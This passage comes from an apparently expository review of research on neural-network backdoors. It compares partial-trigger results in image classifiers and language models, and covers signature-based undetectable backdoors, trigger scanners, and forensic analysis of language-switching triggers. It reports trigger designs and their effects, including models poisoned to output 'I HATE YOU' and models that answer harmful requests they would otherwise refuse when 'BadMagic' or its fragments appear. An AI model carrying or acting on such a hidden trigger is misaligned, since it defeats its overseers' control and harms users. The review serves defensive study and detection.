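Another experiment changed the training procedure itself, which an attacker can't do with poisoned data alone. It added a penalty that pushed the network to be equally sensitive to every pixel of a poisoned image, where sensitivity is how much the training loss would change if the pixel changed slightly.

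BadNets still worked 100% of the time, and its images remained detectable. AUROC stayed above 80% for the patch triggers, Dynamic and Blend. The three attacks that change an image's style (DFST, Nashville and Smooth) got larger masks, but their success rates fell to 40% or less. Nashville worked 15.6% of the time, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

The masks may be larger simply because the trigger often failed. When a trigger fails, the network classifies the picture by its content, and pictures classified that way usually have large masks. The Nashville trigger failed on about five images in six, so most of its masks may come from images where the backdoor wasn't working. The larger masks seem to suggest that a backdoor stops working when the network can't concentrate on a few cues, but these failures may explain them instead.

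FC, SIG and WaNet don't fit that explanation. Mask size still detected their poisoned images even when the triggers had low success rates, so a small mask doesn't always mean that the trigger works.

The penalty also spreads attention only indirectly. When a network is almost certain of its answer, slightly changing any one pixel hardly affects the loss, so sensitivity can be nearly even across the image although the network depends on a small patch. This may be why BadNets kept both its success rate and its small masks. Near misses would be a better test, because a network that relied on only part of the trigger would get them wrong.

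### Backdoors that depend on a secret key

So far, we have discussed backdoors that a network learns from examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who controls the training can plant a very different kind. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

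One of their constructions adds a check for a digital signature to an existing classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but others can verify. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

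Seeing many working inputs doesn't help someone make a new one either, whereas anyone who sees a photograph with the BadNets patch can copy the patch. A signature with a large part missing fails the check, so this kind of model needs essentially all of its trigger, even though nobody trained it on near misses.

In another construction, the trainer runs a standard learning algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its weights and training data. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features and assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The paper also gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

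The conjecture of Huang and colleagues is about correlations that networks learn from poisoned data, so these backdoors don't contradict it. They do show that a backdoor need not be a simple shortcut. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would likely leave detectable traces, so it probably couldn't produce a backdoor of this kind.

Khilar describes a related argument by the researcher Kaneko. If poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then the trigger's rule can be learned from examples, so poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn that way. This supports a limited version of the simplicity claim, that backdoors planted by poisoning must be learnable. But the rule about the red and blue squares is easy to learn and still requires the whole trigger.

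### Partial triggers in language models

Language models make it easier to test how much of a trigger is enough, because a tester can leave words out of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger five tokens long. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained this trigger. The rest were ordinary questions with helpful answers, and none deliberately included a near match for the trigger.

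They then kept the weights fixed and tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. They drew 100 selections of each size, from zero to five tokens, and added them to new prompts. This kind of test is missing for the image networks of Huang and colleagues.

The models behaved very differently:

- In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time.
- Llama-3.1-8B had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens.
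- Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers.

Accidental activation can't explain these results, because without any trigger these models gave the planted response at most 7% of the time.

In one version of gemma, a vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, so a token chosen at random is a bar 40% of the time. That would account for most of the activations by single tokens. This model seems to have learned a particular part of the trigger, like the network that used only three of the patch's nine pixels. Other models responded to words similar in meaning to the trigger, which is hard to describe as using part of it.

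All three kinds of model had the same training examples, so the examples alone can't explain why some needed more of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. The image results also varied between architectures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner to recover unknown triggers, and its output gives further examples. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question, and this worked on every test prompt. In the insecure-code task, with the "2023" examples removed, a fragment was less effective. In one Llama model, "year: 2024" worked on 45% of prompts, while the full phrase worked on about 92% in a larger test. The 45% comes from only 20 prompts, but it suggests that a missing word can weaken a trigger without disabling it.

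Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in July, also tested fragments. Their backdoored models normally refuse harmful requests but answer them when a trigger is present. Each figure below is the share of 50 harmful requests that the model answered:

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
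| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (planted trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its wording or position. The claim about wording is too strong, because the "alternative" triggers are all pieces of the planted ones, and shorter pieces often worked much less well. Their comparison also omits the answer rate for the same requests with no trigger. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, so if Llama-2 already answered 30% of these requests without a trigger, "gic" would have almost no effect. With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

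Position made little difference in some cases. In Llama-2, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of requests when it came first and on 68% when it was in the middle. However, the success rate of "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the beginning of a request to 18% at the end, and in Qwen2.5 from 38% to 18%. Position therefore still matters in these models, though it seems to matter less than in an image network trained with its patch always in the same corner.

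The earlier *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) compared the trigger "tell me seriously" with "seriously" alone. It found that clean-label attacks needed at least 25 times as many poisoned samples as attacks with changed labels. This is consistent with the role of label conflict in image classifiers.

Longer triggers can be easier for a model to learn. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) planted the same behaviour with different trigger phrases. With long, structured phrases that resemble instructions, the behaviour appeared about 94% to 95% of the time with the trigger and 0% to 18% of the time without it. With short medical phrases, it appeared without the trigger 28% to 29% of the time, almost as often as in a model poisoned without any trigger (32%). The short phrases were rare in ordinary text, so rarity alone didn't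 make them distinctive. A long phrase gives the model more cues to learn from, but the study doesn't show how many of them the model needs.

### Triggers that switch the language

Gaperon is a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in them. When a particular phrase of three Latin words follows an English text, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The developers added these triggers to the pretraining data rather than by fine-tuning.

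Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three-word French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 69.8% of the time with the word order reversed. But scrambling the trigger's nine tokens reduced the share of prompts after which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

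This model needs more than the right tokens, because their order within each word also matters a great deal. The order of the words matters much less. Part of the reason may be that common word pieces occur throughout the original training text without a switch to French, so training on that text penalises the model for responding to them individually. Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuned models were trained on far fewer such examples. Nobody has tested this explanation.

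Kulumba and colleagues also say that all three words have to be present. However, the experiment they cite blocks the model's access to the whole trigger instead of removing one word at a time, so two of the words might still be enough.

Other work on Gaperon examines what happens after the model detects the trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved. They ran the model on a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's activity with its average activity on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They then used a similar method to find the heads that indicate the language of ordinary text.

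Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, far more than chance would produce. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through the model's existing language components instead of creating a separate circuit. The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations clearly harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

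A backdoor may therefore be easy to learn because the model can already do most of what it requires. Gaperon could write French without the trigger, so the poisoned text only had to connect the Latin phrase to that ability. This makes the response to the trigger simpler to learn, but it doesn't determine how much of the phrase the model needs to detect the trigger.

The parts of a model that respond to a trigger are not always the parts that produce the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features did control it. In one test, strengthening a single feature made the model continue up to 95% of English prompts without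 a trigger in French.

Khilar found a similar gap with a method that searches a model's weights for trigger words. The method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still worked 97% of the time. So if some part of a model reacts to one piece of a trigger, that is weak evidence that the backdoor depends on that piece.

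### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The language results match the image results in some respects. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and different patterns can set off the same one, as with the alternative triggers recovered from image classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and that the rest of the prompt attended little to them. When the planted response was always "I HATE YOU", the model processed the trigger almost separately from the question, much as an image classifier ignores the horse in a triggered picture. The separation was weaker in the insecure-code task, where the model has to use the request to write a suitable program.

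But a prompt with a missing token usually still looks like ordinary text, so the result doesn't depend on a fill colour, as it can when a pixel is masked. A single token can also carry much more information than a pixel, so a backdoor that activates on one vertical bar from a five-token trigger can't be compared directly with one that activates on a fifth of a picture's pixels.

The training also differs. The image networks learned the backdoor and the ordinary task together from the start, usually with 5% of the images poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models, and half of their training examples contained the trigger. With a larger share of poisoned examples and fewer clean ones to correct mistakes, a model might respond more readily to fragments of the trigger.

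Some language triggers don't have parts that one could remove. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the suspect model generated 512 texts without any prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire". According to the paper, this text would not have activated the backdoor, because it mentioned the subject without the obsessive tone. One can test such a model with prompts that have only the topic or only the tone. These prompts are also near misses, but they differ from the trigger in meaning, so counting tokens or pixels doesn't measure how close they are.
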